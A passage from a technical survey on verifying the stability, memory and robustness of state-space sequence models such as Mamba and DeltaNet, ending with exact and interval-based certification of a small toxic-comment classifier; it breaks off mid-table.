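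The proof needs no lower limit on Δ. When Δ is tiny, the state decays very slowly, but the input term is also very small, and the two effects cancel. A verifier that bounds them separately loses this cancellation. Suppose λ = M = 1 and Δ ranges from 0.001 to 0.1. The largest possible input term is 1 − exp(−0.1), about 0.095, and the slowest decay removes 0.1% of the state per step. Dividing the first by the second gives a bound of about 95, but the true bound is 1. Humphries and Midgley found almost exactly this loss, a factor of 95 or 96, when they ran ordinary interval arithmetic on a small trained model with that range of timescales.

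M still has to be derived. Both B_t and u_t are activations, so a large input could in principle make c_t large. In practice, each Mamba block begins with a layer normalisation, which rescales its input so that no entry exceeds a limit set by the layer's width and trained weights. Propagating this limit through the following layers gives an M that holds for every input.

The released Mamba code uses a slightly different recurrence, which keeps the factor Ā_t but replaces the input term with Δ_t·B_t·u_t. Humphries and Midgley show that the update is still a weighted average if one multiplies the equilibrium by x/(1 − exp(−x)), where x = λΔ_t. With λ = 1, this multiplier is 1.05 at Δ = 0.1 and 10 at Δ = 10, and it grows without bound as Δ increases. The released version therefore needs an upper bound on the timescale, which a bound on z_t provides, as well as a bound on B_t·u_t.

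Rounding can break the argument too. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, exp(−0.001) rounds to exactly 1. If a cell uses this rounded factor with the released input term, its state never decays, and each step adds 0.001·B·u. With λ = B = u = 1 and accurate additions, the state reaches 10 after 10,000 steps, whereas the exact cell's state is close to 1. The proof also does not cover Mamba-3, a 2026 version with complex-valued transitions, because a complex factor cannot be the weight in an average.

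### No uniform rate of forgetting

For S4 and the LRU, one number in the weights gives a rate at which the effect of the starting state decays, whatever the input. Mamba has no such number, because for any proposed decay rate, some value of z makes the decay slower. As Δ = softplus(z) tends to 0, the factor exp(−λΔ) tends to 1. With λ = 1, the state takes about 6,900 steps to halve at z ≈ −9.2, where Δ ≈ 0.0001, and more than 300 million steps at z = −20.

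When two runs receive the same input but start from different states, the gap between them shrinks by the factor Ā_t at each step. The runs converge only if the timescales add up to infinity. For example, if the timescales are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum stays below 1.65, and with λ = 1 about 19% of the initial gap remains forever.

Long memory depends on exactly these small timescales. Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, points out that a Mamba cell remembers a distant item only if Δ stays near 0 throughout the interval in between. This "freeze time" idea comes from *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (2025). If the timescale instead averages at least 0.01 over every such interval and λ = 1, at most 0.005% of the state survives 1,000 steps. Horbatko adds that freezing can fail when relevant and irrelevant items look alike to the layer, since the layer may then keep or overwrite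 the wrong ones. (*Sessa* proposes a rival architecture, but this part of its argument follows directly from the recurrence.)

A designer can restore a guaranteed rate by setting a lower bound on Δ. One model that Humphries and Midgley trained keeps Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, and its smallest trained λ is 0.912. Every cell in it therefore halves its dependence on the starting state within about 760 steps, for every input, but no cell can retain anything for much longer than that. Ordinary softplus timescales also have a lower bound once a verifier has bounded z, but for one trained model the best bound Humphries and Midgley could certify was about 10⁻²¹, which is too small to give a useful rate of forgetting.

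### Three analyses of stability

Boundedness and forgetting concern a single input sequence. Sensitivity compares two, and it is harder to analyze because a change in the input can also change the timescale. For example, in a cell with λ = 1, state 1 and equilibrium 0, altering one input item might raise the timescale from 0.001 to 3. The original run keeps 99.9% of its state at that step, while the altered run keeps 5%. Three published analyses all find Mamba stable in some sense, but they treat this change in timescale very differently.

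Halloran and colleagues studied whether Mamba tolerates the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic, because the official implementations came with advice against training in 16-bit. They computed the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run average rate at which a small gap between two runs grows. A positive exponent means exponential growth. For a Mamba cell, the logarithm of each factor is −λΔ_t, so the exponent is −λ times the average timescale, which is never positive. The exponent can be zero, as it is for the timescales 1, 1/4, 1/9, … above, and then the gap may never close.

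The calculation fixes Δ, B and C at their values from the original run. This is valid for a disturbance to one layer's state, because the state doesn't affect that layer's own coefficients. But Halloran and colleagues also state their theorem for small changes to the input, which change the coefficients. The calculation doesn't cover the jump from 0.001 to 3 or a rounding error in Δ itself.

Their experiments are somewhat reassuring. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed Mamba's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by an average of 0.10 percentage points in one 16-bit format and 0.48 in another, bfloat16. For Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, the changes were 0.13 and 0.41. When they also fine-tuned the models in reduced precision, Mamba deviated less than Pythia. These are averages over ordinary test questions, so they do not bound the worst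 case.

*Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (Zubić and Scaramuzza, 2025) models the input as two separate signals, a selection signal that sets the coefficients and a driving input that acts on the state. A Mamba layer uses one vector for both, but separating them makes it possible to seek guarantees that hold for every sequence of coefficients the selection signal could produce.

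Their main tool is passivity. A system is passive if its stored energy never rises faster than the driving input supplies it, where the supply is the product of input and output. For a single cell with stored energy ½qh², and without the direct path from input to output, this means

−qλh² + qBhu ≤ Chu for every h and u

The left side is the rate at which the energy changes. Since u can be large and of either sign, the inequality holds only if C = qB. For one energy function to cover every selection value, C must be the same multiple of B for every item in every sequence. Mamba computes B and C with separate weights, and nothing forces them to keep this ratio. A direct path from input to output relaxes the condition somewhat, but it is still strong. For the whole state, it becomes a matrix inequality that must hold for every selection value. Zubić and Scaramuzza present it as a sufficient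 condition and do not claim that trained Mamba models meet it.

The condition leads to what they call "irreversible forgetting". If q = 0, the cell stores no energy, and C = qB makes the output weight 0 for every item, so no later input can make that part of the state affect the output again.

Under a related matrix condition, they prove input-to-state stability, which means that for any schedule, the size of the state is at most a term that fades with time plus a term that depends on the size of the driving input. This bound applies separately to each run in the example, both the one that keeps its memory and the one that loses it. The difference between two runs with the same schedule solves the same linear equation, so the theorem also bounds that difference. If the schedules differ, the theorem bounds only the size of each state.

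Zubić and Scaramuzza also turned the passivity inequality into a training penalty for Mamba, evaluated at sampled inputs. They tested it in a forecasting model that uses Mamba for long-range patterns, on seven datasets with four forecasting horizons each. In all 28 cases, the average violation fell by about 92% and the squared forecasting error rose by less than 0.018%. The penalty did not make forecasts more accurate on inputs corrupted with noise, spikes or gaps. A smaller violation on sampled inputs also does not certify that the inequality holds for all inputs.

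Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, treat Mamba as a linear parameter-varying system, meaning that its matrices depend on a quantity that changes from step to step, in this case the input. Such a system can be unstable even if each matrix is stable on its own, but this cannot happen with Mamba's real diagonal factors. They prove boundedness with the clock picture, in which the scan samples a fixed continuous-time system at irregular moments. Irregular sampling cannot make a stable system unstable.

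For sensitivity they compare two runs with different inputs and therefore different clocks. Their bound has one term for the changed input and another for the changed timescales, and it grows linearly with the length of the sequence. Of the three analyses, this is the only one that bounds the gap in the example. The assumptions are still narrow: according to Humphries and Midgley, the result covers one layer without normalisation, for inputs in a known bounded set. (Their own bound, which measures changes of Δ on a logarithmic scale, does not grow with length.)

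| Analysis | Δ, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halloran and colleagues | Held at the values of one run | Gaps in the state do not grow exponentially |
| Zubić and Scaramuzza | Any schedule, chosen separately from the driving input | The state is bounded and forgets its start, if a matrix condition holds for every selection value |
| Cao and colleagues | Change with the input in each run | The gap between runs is bounded, but the bound grows with length |

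None of these results covers a complete Mamba network inside a control loop. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses such a network to predict the effects of possible actions, which the controller then compares. An existing theorem would guarantee that the loop is stable if the network had a known limit on its sensitivity and its prediction errors were small enough in proportion. The paper outlines how to derive such a limit through the convolution, the changing timescale and the products of signals, but leaves the full stability proof to later work.

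### Measuring which modes a trained model uses

Hankel singular values give a fixed ranking of the modes of a time-invariant core, but a selective core has no such ranking. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) instead measures what each mode contributes along a particular input.

Because the core is diagonal, a channel's output is exactly the sum of one contribution per mode (the state times its output weight and the gate), plus the direct path. For each pair of modes in a channel, including each mode paired with itself, Bhattacharya multiplies their contributions at every step and adds up the products over a stretch of text. With 16 modes this gives 136 distinct numbers. The squared error from leaving out any set of modes is then the sum of these numbers over all pairs in the set, with pairs of different modes counted twice.

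The pairs matter because modes can cancel each other. Suppose that over two steps one mode contributes 1 and 1, and another contributes −1 and −1. Leaving out only one causes a squared error of 2, but leaving out both causes none, since 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 0. A method that scored the modes separately would keep both.

Bhattacharya tested the predictions by switching off modes in running models, in 4,464 combinations of layer, text and number of modes. The predicted and measured errors typically agreed to about one part in a million. The models had from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, and the texts were English prose, code and technical writing in stretches of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

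The set of important modes changed with the text. In the most affected layer of each model, keeping the half of the modes that mattered most on other texts caused about twice as much error as keeping the half that mattered most on the current text. This suggests a risk in Chahine and colleagues' idea of reducing a selective core by averaging its dynamics over inputs, because an average can miss modes that matter for a particular input.

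To find the cause, Bhattacharya froze one signal at a time at its average value and compared the two errors again. A ratio of 1 in the table means that a choice made for the current text is no better than a fixed one.

| Signals in the 130-million-parameter Mamba | Error of text-specific choice ÷ error of fixed choice |
|---|---|
| All change with the input | 0.70 |
| Δ frozen | 0.72 |
| C frozen | 0.84 |
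| B frozen | 0.96 |

Most of the effect comes from B, which determines where in the state each token is written. The timescale Δ contributes almost nothing, although it alone controls forgetting at each step. One reason is that all the modes in a channel share the same Δ, so it cannot select one mode as directly as B can. A verifier who tracked only the changing eigenvalues would miss most of how the input changes the model's use of its state.

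The slow modes moved in and out of the most important half most often. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how often this happens, the slowest tenth scored 0.78 and the fast modes about 0.3. Forgetting is also hardest to prove for the slow modes.

Bhattacharya tested the practical effect by pruning half of the modes from the 130-million-parameter model. Removing them by a fixed ranking raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better) from 12.4 to 14.2. Choosing the modes separately for each text gave 11.8, which is better than the full model, but he chose them using the same text on which he scored the model. When he chose the modes on the first half of a text and scored the second half, only about a quarter of the gain over the fixed ranking remained, and the full model was better again.

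The measurement is therefore exact only for a completed run, and it gives no bound for the next input. It also covers only one layer at a time, because removing modes from one layer changes the inputs of all later ones. In Mamba-2, a normalisation step after the recurrence mixes the modes, so the exact formula applies only up to that step and does not cover the whole layer.

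## DeltaNet and negative eigenvalues: linear cores that track state

A Mamba cell stays bounded because its factors lie between 0 and 1. The same restriction prevents it from doing a task as simple as computing whether it has read an odd number of ones. Newer cores loosen this restriction in several ways. Allowing negative eigenvalues in a diagonal core makes verification only slightly harder. But the most capable of the newer cores also mix the entries of the state, so the eigenvalues of the individual steps no longer determine how the state changes over many steps.

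### Parity and the sign of an eigenvalue

State tracking means computing the condition that a sequence of changes leads to, such as the chess position after a list of moves. The simplest case is parity, which is whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of 1s. Each 1 flips the parity and each 0 leaves it unchanged. A scalar core solves this by starting its state at 1 and multiplying it by −1 for every 1 and by 1 for every 0. The state is then 1 after an even number of 1s and −1 after an odd number, for sequences of any length.

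Suppose the factor for a 1 is 0.9, each 1 also adds 1 to the state, and the input is all ones. The state then approaches its fixed point, 10, and stops changing after about 140 steps in 32-bit arithmetic, so odd and even counts give the same state. With a factor of exactly 1, the state counts the ones, but the count eventually becomes too large for any fixed number format to store exactly, and the output layers must learn to distinguish odd from even.

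In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove that a linear recurrent model with fixed precision and any finite number of layers can solve parity at every length only if some transition matrix (the matrix that multiplies the state at one step) has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Counting modulo 3 requires some product of transition matrices to have a non-real eigenvalue, because with real eigenvalues a long run of identical inputs leaves the state alternating between at most two values.

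Grazzi and colleagues tested this by replacing each Mamba factor s with 2s − 1, which widens its range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] with no extra compute. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, a core with non-diagonal matrices. They trained the models on sequences of 3 to 40 items and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is random guessing.

| Model and eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic, no brackets |
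|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 |

These are the best of three runs. Mamba's low score on arithmetic fits the second theorem, since products of real diagonal matrices have only real eigenvalues.

Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, work out exactly which finite-state tasks a selective diagonal core with nonnegative factors can solve at finite precision. They are the star-free languages, which an automaton can recognise without counting modulo any number. Checking that a string has the form 010101… is star-free, and parity is not. Another star-free task is to recall the last bit that a "write" instruction stored, however many irrelevant bits came afterwards. Two layers suffice: one notes the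 latest instruction, and the other overwrites its state after a write and otherwise multiplies it by 1. Transformers generalise poorly on this task. (Mamba's timescale is always positive, so its cells reach a factor of exactly 1 only through rounding.)

S4 and the LRU can have complex eigenvalues, but they apply the same ones to every input, so they cannot flip the state on a 1 and hold it on a 0. Sarrof and colleagues prove that such time-invariant cores also fail at parity, at least when the eigenvalues' angles are rational multiples of a full turn.

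### When the order of changes matters

Parity depends only on the number of ones in the input, but many tasks also depend on order. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves it to the third position, while the same swaps in the opposite order move it to the second. The standard hard case is S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The model reads a sequence of rearrangements and must report their combined effect.

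Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits with majority gates. Composing rearrangements of five objects is complete for NC¹, a class most theorists believe is larger. If it is, no S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for sequences of every length. Tracking a chess position from moves written as source and target squares is just as hard.

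The proof uses the diagonal structure that also makes these cores easy to read. A product of diagonal matrices splits into separate products of numbers, which constant-depth circuits can compute. The argument also covers non-diagonal matrices that share one fixed set of eigenvectors. To exceed this limit, a core needs either a nonlinearity inside the recurrence or input-dependent matrices without common eigenvectors. Parity is in TC⁰, so the theorem does not exclude it. Merrill and colleagues let precision grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, whereas the parity results above depend on fixed precision.

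In their experiments on the 60 even permutations of five objects, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. One layer was enough for a classical recurrent network and for a linear core whose full transition matrix depends on the input. But full matrices take a lot of compute to train, and nothing in their form bounds their norm.

### DeltaNet and DeltaProduct

DeltaNet is a compromise between diagonal and full matrices. Its state H is a matrix that works as a lookup table, and each input supplies a key k of length 1, a value v and a strength β. The update is

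H′ = (I − βkkᵀ)H + βkvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and kkᵀ picks out the part of the state along k. Looking up the key k after the update gives (1 − β) times the old value plus β times v. With β = 1 the new value replaces the old one, and everything stored at perpendicular keys stays as it was.

The transition matrix I − βkkᵀ has the eigenvalue 1 − β along k and the eigenvalue 1 in every perpendicular direction. In the original model, β lies between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues doubled it, so β can approach 2, where the transition is a reflection. For two cups and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix I − 2kkᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps them. One layer of this DeltaNet can therefore track any sequence of swaps, and it learned to do so for five objects. With β below 1, even five layers generalised only slightly beyond the training length.

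A rearrangement that moves more than two objects needs several swaps. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies several DeltaNet matrices at each step, each with its own key and strength. With n matrices per step, one layer can track rearrangements that move up to n + 1 objects. Two matrices are also enough for adding modulo any number, because two reflections make a rotation. With enough matrices and layers, such models can recognise every regular language, meaning every language a finite automaton can recognise, although the construction in the proof by Grazzi and colleagues may need exponentially many layers.

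The experiments mostly agree with this count. Models trained on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and tested on up to 512 needed two factors for three objects and four factors for five. For four objects the theorem suggests three factors, but two were enough. This works because the 24 rearrangements of four objects correspond to the rotations of a cube, and a rotation in three dimensions takes only two reflections. Siems and colleagues found a head (one of the parallel cores in a layer) in the trained model that had learned this solution. Both of its strengths were near 2, and three dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in its keys.

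### Mamba-3 and tracking variables in code

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead brings back the complex numbers that Mamba dropped. The model multiplies each pair of state entries by a decay factor and rotates it by an angle computed from the input. A half turn for every 1 solves parity, and a third of a turn counts modulo 3. On a scale where 0% is random guessing, Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity, 98.5% on modular arithmetic without brackets and 87.8% with brackets, while Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, 47.8% and 0.9%.

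These rotations always act on the same pairs of entries, so their order doesn't matter within a layer. Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, tested Mamba-3 on sequences of 64 swaps of five objects. One block (a layer with its surrounding operations) got the final arrangement right 0.78% of the time, chance level, and four blocks reached 52.9%. A single block with an added DeltaNet-style reflection term reached 100%. They also trained the model on a simulated shell game with irregular timing and at most 16 swaps. It still found the ball in 87.8% of games with 128 swaps, while DeltaProduct fell to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

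State tracking also matters when a model reads code. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained 280-million-parameter models to predict the text of Python sessions that shuffle five variables and occasionally print some of them. DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task in all five training runs and still tracked the variables in sessions longer than those in training. A transformer and the original DeltaNet did not. One head in layer 12 consistently set β to about 2. Restricting that head to nonnegative eigenvalues sharply reduced accuracy, but restricting any other head in the layer made no difference. This is encouraging for a verifier because the eigenvalue of −1 that the theory requires was easy to find in the trained model.

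The result depends on every change appearing in the model's input. If a program swaps two variables at random, the model has to track probabilities, and each new observation requires dividing by the total probability of the remaining cases. A linear core cannot do this division. Suppose two cases each have probability ½, half of each probability moves to a third case, and an observation then rules out the third case. The correct probabilities are ½ and ½ again, but the linear core stores ¼ and ¼. The stored numbers halve each time this happens, and after about 150 rounds they become zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues show similar decay for a second way of storing the probabilities, though only for unfavourable sequences of observations. This does not prove that every linear core would fail, but hidden changes of this kind are common in the settings where world models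 are used.

### Why separate spectra are not enough

In a diagonal core, the eigenvalues of a product are the products of the eigenvalues, entry by entry. If a verifier knows that every factor's eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, it can therefore conclude that no sequence of inputs can make the transitions amplify the state. This fails for general matrices. Let P have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and Q have rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Both have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice erases any state. But PQ has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), so its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. If the inputs alternate between Q and P, a state of (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keeps doubling.

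Eigenvalues can also be uninformative when the state does not grow. Every reflection in the plane has eigenvalues 1 and −1, but the product of two reflections depends on the angle between their keys. Keys 60 degrees apart give a rotation by 120 degrees, which can be used to count modulo 3, while perpendicular keys give a half turn, which can be used to count modulo 2. Fujii and Yamakita's formula shows that two such transitions commute only if the keys are parallel or perpendicular or one of the strengths is zero.

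The right generalisation of the spectral radius is the joint spectral radius, which Rota and Strang introduced in 1960. For a finite set of matrices it is

lim (m → ∞) of max ‖A₁A₂⋯Aₘ‖^(1/m)

where the maximum runs over all products of m matrices from the set, and ‖A‖ is the norm, the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. It is the growth rate per step under the worst possible sequence. As Cicone (2015) explains in *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius*, stability under every sequence comes down to this number, and it is hard to find because matrix multiplication does not commute. All long products die away exactly when it is below 1.

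*On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices* describes a simple way to approximate the joint spectral radius. For products of length m, the m-th root of the largest spectral radius is a lower bound, and the m-th root of the largest norm is an upper bound. For P and Q, the bounds are 0 and 2 at length 1, and both are 2 at length 2, so the joint spectral radius is 2. In general, the number of products to check grows exponentially with their length. According to *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius*, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the joint spectral radius in time polynomial in the matrix size and the inverse of the allowed relative error, even for two matrices of zeros and ones.

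Testing the joint spectral radius against an exact threshold is harder still. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that no algorithm can decide, for every finite set of rational matrices, whether it exceeds 1. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) extends this to sets of just two matrices with positive entries. If the radius is strictly above or below 1, the two bounds will eventually show it. *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system* (2022) notes that the undecidable question is whether it equals 1. This affects any core that neither explodes nor forgets, because its joint spectral radius is exactly 1.

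### How DeltaNet avoids the problem

DeltaNet makes the search unnecessary because its matrices, I − βkkᵀ, are symmetric, and the norm of a symmetric matrix equals its largest absolute eigenvalue. When k has unit length and β is between 0 and 2, the eigenvalues 1 and 1 − β lie between −1 and 1, so the norm is at most 1. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so no sequence of DeltaNet or DeltaProduct transitions can enlarge a state. A verifier only has to check that the code normalises k and keeps β in this range, whatever the trained weights are.

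Small changes to the design can break this guarantee. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues point out that the guarantee would fail if DeltaProduct subtracted several terms βkkᵀ from one identity matrix instead of multiplying the factors. Two terms with the same key and β = 2 would give an eigenvalue of −3. The reflection model of Fujii and Yamakita uses the matrix dI − βkkᵀ, where d is a decay factor below 1. With d = 0.5 and β = 1.9, this matrix has an eigenvalue of −1.4. To recover the guarantee, a verifier would have to show that β never exceeds 1 + d.

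The guarantee also covers only the transitions, not the values that the inputs add. In a one-dimensional DeltaNet with k = 1 and β = 2, the update is h′ = −h + 2v. If h starts at zero and v alternates between 1 and −1, the state goes through 2, −4, 6 and −8 and keeps growing without limit, even though the inputs are bounded. The state can grow at most linearly, so there is still a usable bound for a rollout of known length. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole transition by an input-dependent factor. If this factor never exceeds 0.99, the state in the example stays within 200 of zero, but the model then forgets earlier inputs.

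### Permanent memory against contraction

A linear core with a fixed matrix can store a fact forever only if some eigenvalue has absolute value 1, but it contracts only if every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1. The same conflict arises when the matrices change with the input. If every transition has norm at most 0.999, and two runs differ in one early fact but receive the same inputs afterwards, at most 37% of the difference between their states remains after 1,000 steps, and at most 0.005% after 10,000. The parity core keeps its two possible states exactly 2 apart forever, so they continue to represent different parities.

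A linear core that keeps a fact also keeps any error in it. If a disturbance moves the parity state from 1 to 0.9, the state stays 0.1 away from its correct value, and later errors can add to this. A linear update that shrinks the error along the direction storing the fact also shrinks the gap between the two stored values by the same factor. The nonlinear update x′ = tanh(2x), by contrast, holds one bit permanently and corrects small errors by pulling the state back to the nearer of its two resting states.

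Trained models may approach permanent memory without reaching it. In exact arithmetic, the sigmoid function that computes β never reaches 2, so a learned reflection has an eigenvalue slightly above −1 and the stored fact slowly fades. Fujii and Yamakita's model without rotations, trained on 64 swaps, made no errors on up to 512 swaps in all five runs but did make errors on longer sequences. Occasional resets can help. If an input reveals the full state of the environment, the core can multiply its old state by 0 and write in the new one, which removes accumulated errors. A verifier who knows that such an input arrives at least every 500 steps needs to bound the errors over only 500 steps.

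## A certified linear classifier: computing reachable sets exactly

If a classifier consists of a time-invariant core and a linear readout, a short formula gives the exact range of scores that bounded changes to its input can produce. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a small classifier of this kind using interval propagation. This method is not exact in general, although the paper describes it as exact. On some stable cores, its bounds grow without limit while the true range stays small.

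### Certifying a classifier of toxic comments

The classifier reads comments of up to 64 words. It turns each word into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers, and updates a state of eight numbers with a full 8 × 8 matrix A. A weighted sum of the final state and the last embedding gives the score, and a positive score means "toxic". Thapliyal trained the classifier on 10,000 online comments and tried to certify it on 600 others.

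The certificate covers an attacker who can change every entry of every embedding by at most δ. A correctly classified comment is certified if every score the attacker could produce is on the correct side of zero.

Interval propagation keeps a lower and an upper bound for each entry of the state, so the possible states lie in a box. Suppose the first entry is between 1 and 2, the second is between 0 and 1, and the update computes 0.5 times the first minus 0.3 times the second. The lowest result uses the low end of the first entry and the high end of the second, which gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The highest uses the opposite ends, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. The attacker's change to the next word then widens the interval a little.

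Thapliyal controls the size of the box through the row-sum norm ‖A‖∞, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. Each update multiplies the largest half-width of the box by at most this norm, then adds at most δ‖B‖∞ for the new input. If the norm is below 1, the half-width cannot exceed δ‖B‖∞/(1 − ‖A‖∞), however long the comment is. To encourage this, training adds a hinge penalty proportional to the amount by which the norm exceeds 1. The penalty is zero once the norm drops below 1, and the trained matrix has a norm of 0.999, compared with 1.091 without the penalty.

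| δ | Certified with the penalty | Certified without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

The penalty did not reduce accuracy. Among toxic comments, the certified fraction at δ = 0.0001 rose from 24% to 59%, but this comparison is probably based on very few comments. The percentages for the penalised model are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests that it classified only 34 toxic comments correctly.

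Thapliyal attributes the remaining failures to small margins. Correctly classified toxic comments have an average score of only 0.14, and at δ = 0.001 the half-width of the score range is between 0.11 and 0.18 for most comments. Better features or a training objective that rewards larger scores would therefore help more than a stronger penalty on A. This is plausible, but a narrower bound would also help. The half-width is proportional to δ, so halving the bound would raise the certified fraction at δ = 0.0002 from 48.6% to 59.2%, the fraction now certified at δ = 0.0001.

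These disturbances are also small compared with changes to the words themselves. In this classifier's embedding space, a disturbance of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. Disturbances become large enough to turn some words into their synonyms at about 0.001, and the penalised model certifies a quarter of the comments at that size.

### The exact range of the score

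Take the recurrence x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) with the output y(k) = Cx(k) + Du(k), where y is a single score. If the attacker adds e(k) to the input at step k, the score at step T changes by

De(T) + CBe(T−1) + CABe(T−2) + … + CAᵀ⁻¹Be(0)

where the exponent T − 1 counts steps. Each entry of each disturbance appears once, multiplied by a fixed weight. The attacker gets the largest possible increase by setting every entry to δ or −δ, whichever matches the sign of its weight. Flipping all the signs gives the largest decrease, and smaller disturbances give every value in between. The half-width of the range is therefore exactly

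δ·(‖D‖₁ + ‖CB‖₁ + ‖CAB‖₁ + … + ‖CAᵀ⁻¹B‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a row. (In Thapliyal's version the latest word enters the state before the readout, so it reaches the score along two paths at once. The first two terms then merge into ‖D + CB‖₁.)

The half-width depends on the weights, δ and the comment's length, but not on its words, so a verifier can compute it once for each length and then certify every comment whose score is further from zero than the half-width. Each new term needs only the previous row CAᵏ multiplied by A, so the computation takes only about 20,000 multiplications for 64 words, eight states and 32 inputs. S4 uses the same numbers CAᵏB as its convolution kernel during training.

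The reachable states form a zonotope, a shape made by starting at a center and adding line segments, each scaled by any factor from −1 to 1. According to *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019), the exact reachable set of a linear system with zonotope-shaped disturbances is again a zonotope. After 64 words, the classifier's set has 2,048 segments in eight dimensions, one for each embedding entry. A verifier checking one score doesn't need to store them all. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) uses the support function, which gives the furthest extent of a set in one direction. For a zonotope, this is the center's value in that direction plus the sum of the absolute values of the segments' components in that direction, which is the sum above.

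For sequences of unlimited length, control engineers call the sum of all the terms the worst-case peak gain. Volkova, Hilaire and Lauter (2015), in *Reliable evaluation of the Worst-Case Peak Gain matrix in multiple precision*, compute it with a guaranteed bound on the error, including rounding. They add up a chosen number of terms and use the eigenvalues to bound the rest. For a vehicle controller with ten states and a spectral radius of 0.986, an error below 1/32 took 220 terms and 0.11 seconds, and an error below 2⁻⁵³ took 2,153 terms and 1.5 seconds.

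A linear classifier also allows an exact check of real word changes. Suppose the attacker can replace each word with any synonym on that word's list. Because the words' contributions to the score add up, the verifier can find the most harmful synonym at each position separately and sum the changes in the score. The total is the exact worst case over all combinations, even though their number grows exponentially with the length of the comment.

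Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, study this kind of attack on S4 and other text classifiers. They bound how strongly the output of a single step responds to the current embedding and the previous state, and train the model to keep these bounds small. The one-step bounds are exact for an S4 cell, but certifying a whole sentence requires chaining them, and taking absolute values at every step loses information as the box does.

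### How a rotation inflates the box

Each step of interval propagation multiplies the half-widths of the box by |A|, the matrix A with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and adds the effect of the new disturbance. For the score, the term ‖CAᵏB‖₁ therefore becomes the sum of the entries of |C||A|ᵏ|B|. Interval propagation takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel as they can in the exact formula, which multiplies first.

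*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same difference arises in linear networks with several layers. A recurrence over 64 steps is such a network, with the same matrix in every layer. For two layers, the results agree for every input box only if no entry of the matrix product is a sum containing terms of opposite signs. Nonnegative weights always satisfy this condition.

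Thapliyal is right that each step adds no unnecessary width, because the new box is the smallest one that contains the image of the old box. But that image is usually not a box, so the new box contains corners that no sequence of inputs can reach, and the next step treats them as possible states. Thapliyal also acknowledges in the limitations that tighter bounds might certify more comments, which would be impossible if the computed range were exact.

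Rotations show the problem most clearly. When a square is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works through Moore's classical example, in which each turn is applied to the previous box and the result is boxed again. Eight turns return the original square to its starting position, but the final box is 16 times as wide. Numerical analysts call this growth the wrapping effect.

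Now let A be 0.9 times a rotation by 45 degrees. Its rows are approximately (0.636, −0.636) and (0.636, 0.636), its spectral radius is 0.9 and its row-sum norm is about 1.27. A disturbance of up to δ acts on each entry of the state at every step. A disturbance from k steps ago has been turned k times, so its largest effect on the first entry is 0.9ᵏδ if k is even and √2·0.9ᵏδ if k is odd. Adding these up gives

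δ·(1 + 0.9√2)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 12δ

The box instead grows by a factor of 1.27 at each step, plus δ.

| Steps | True half-width | Half-width of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ | δ |
| 2 | 2.3δ | 2.3δ |
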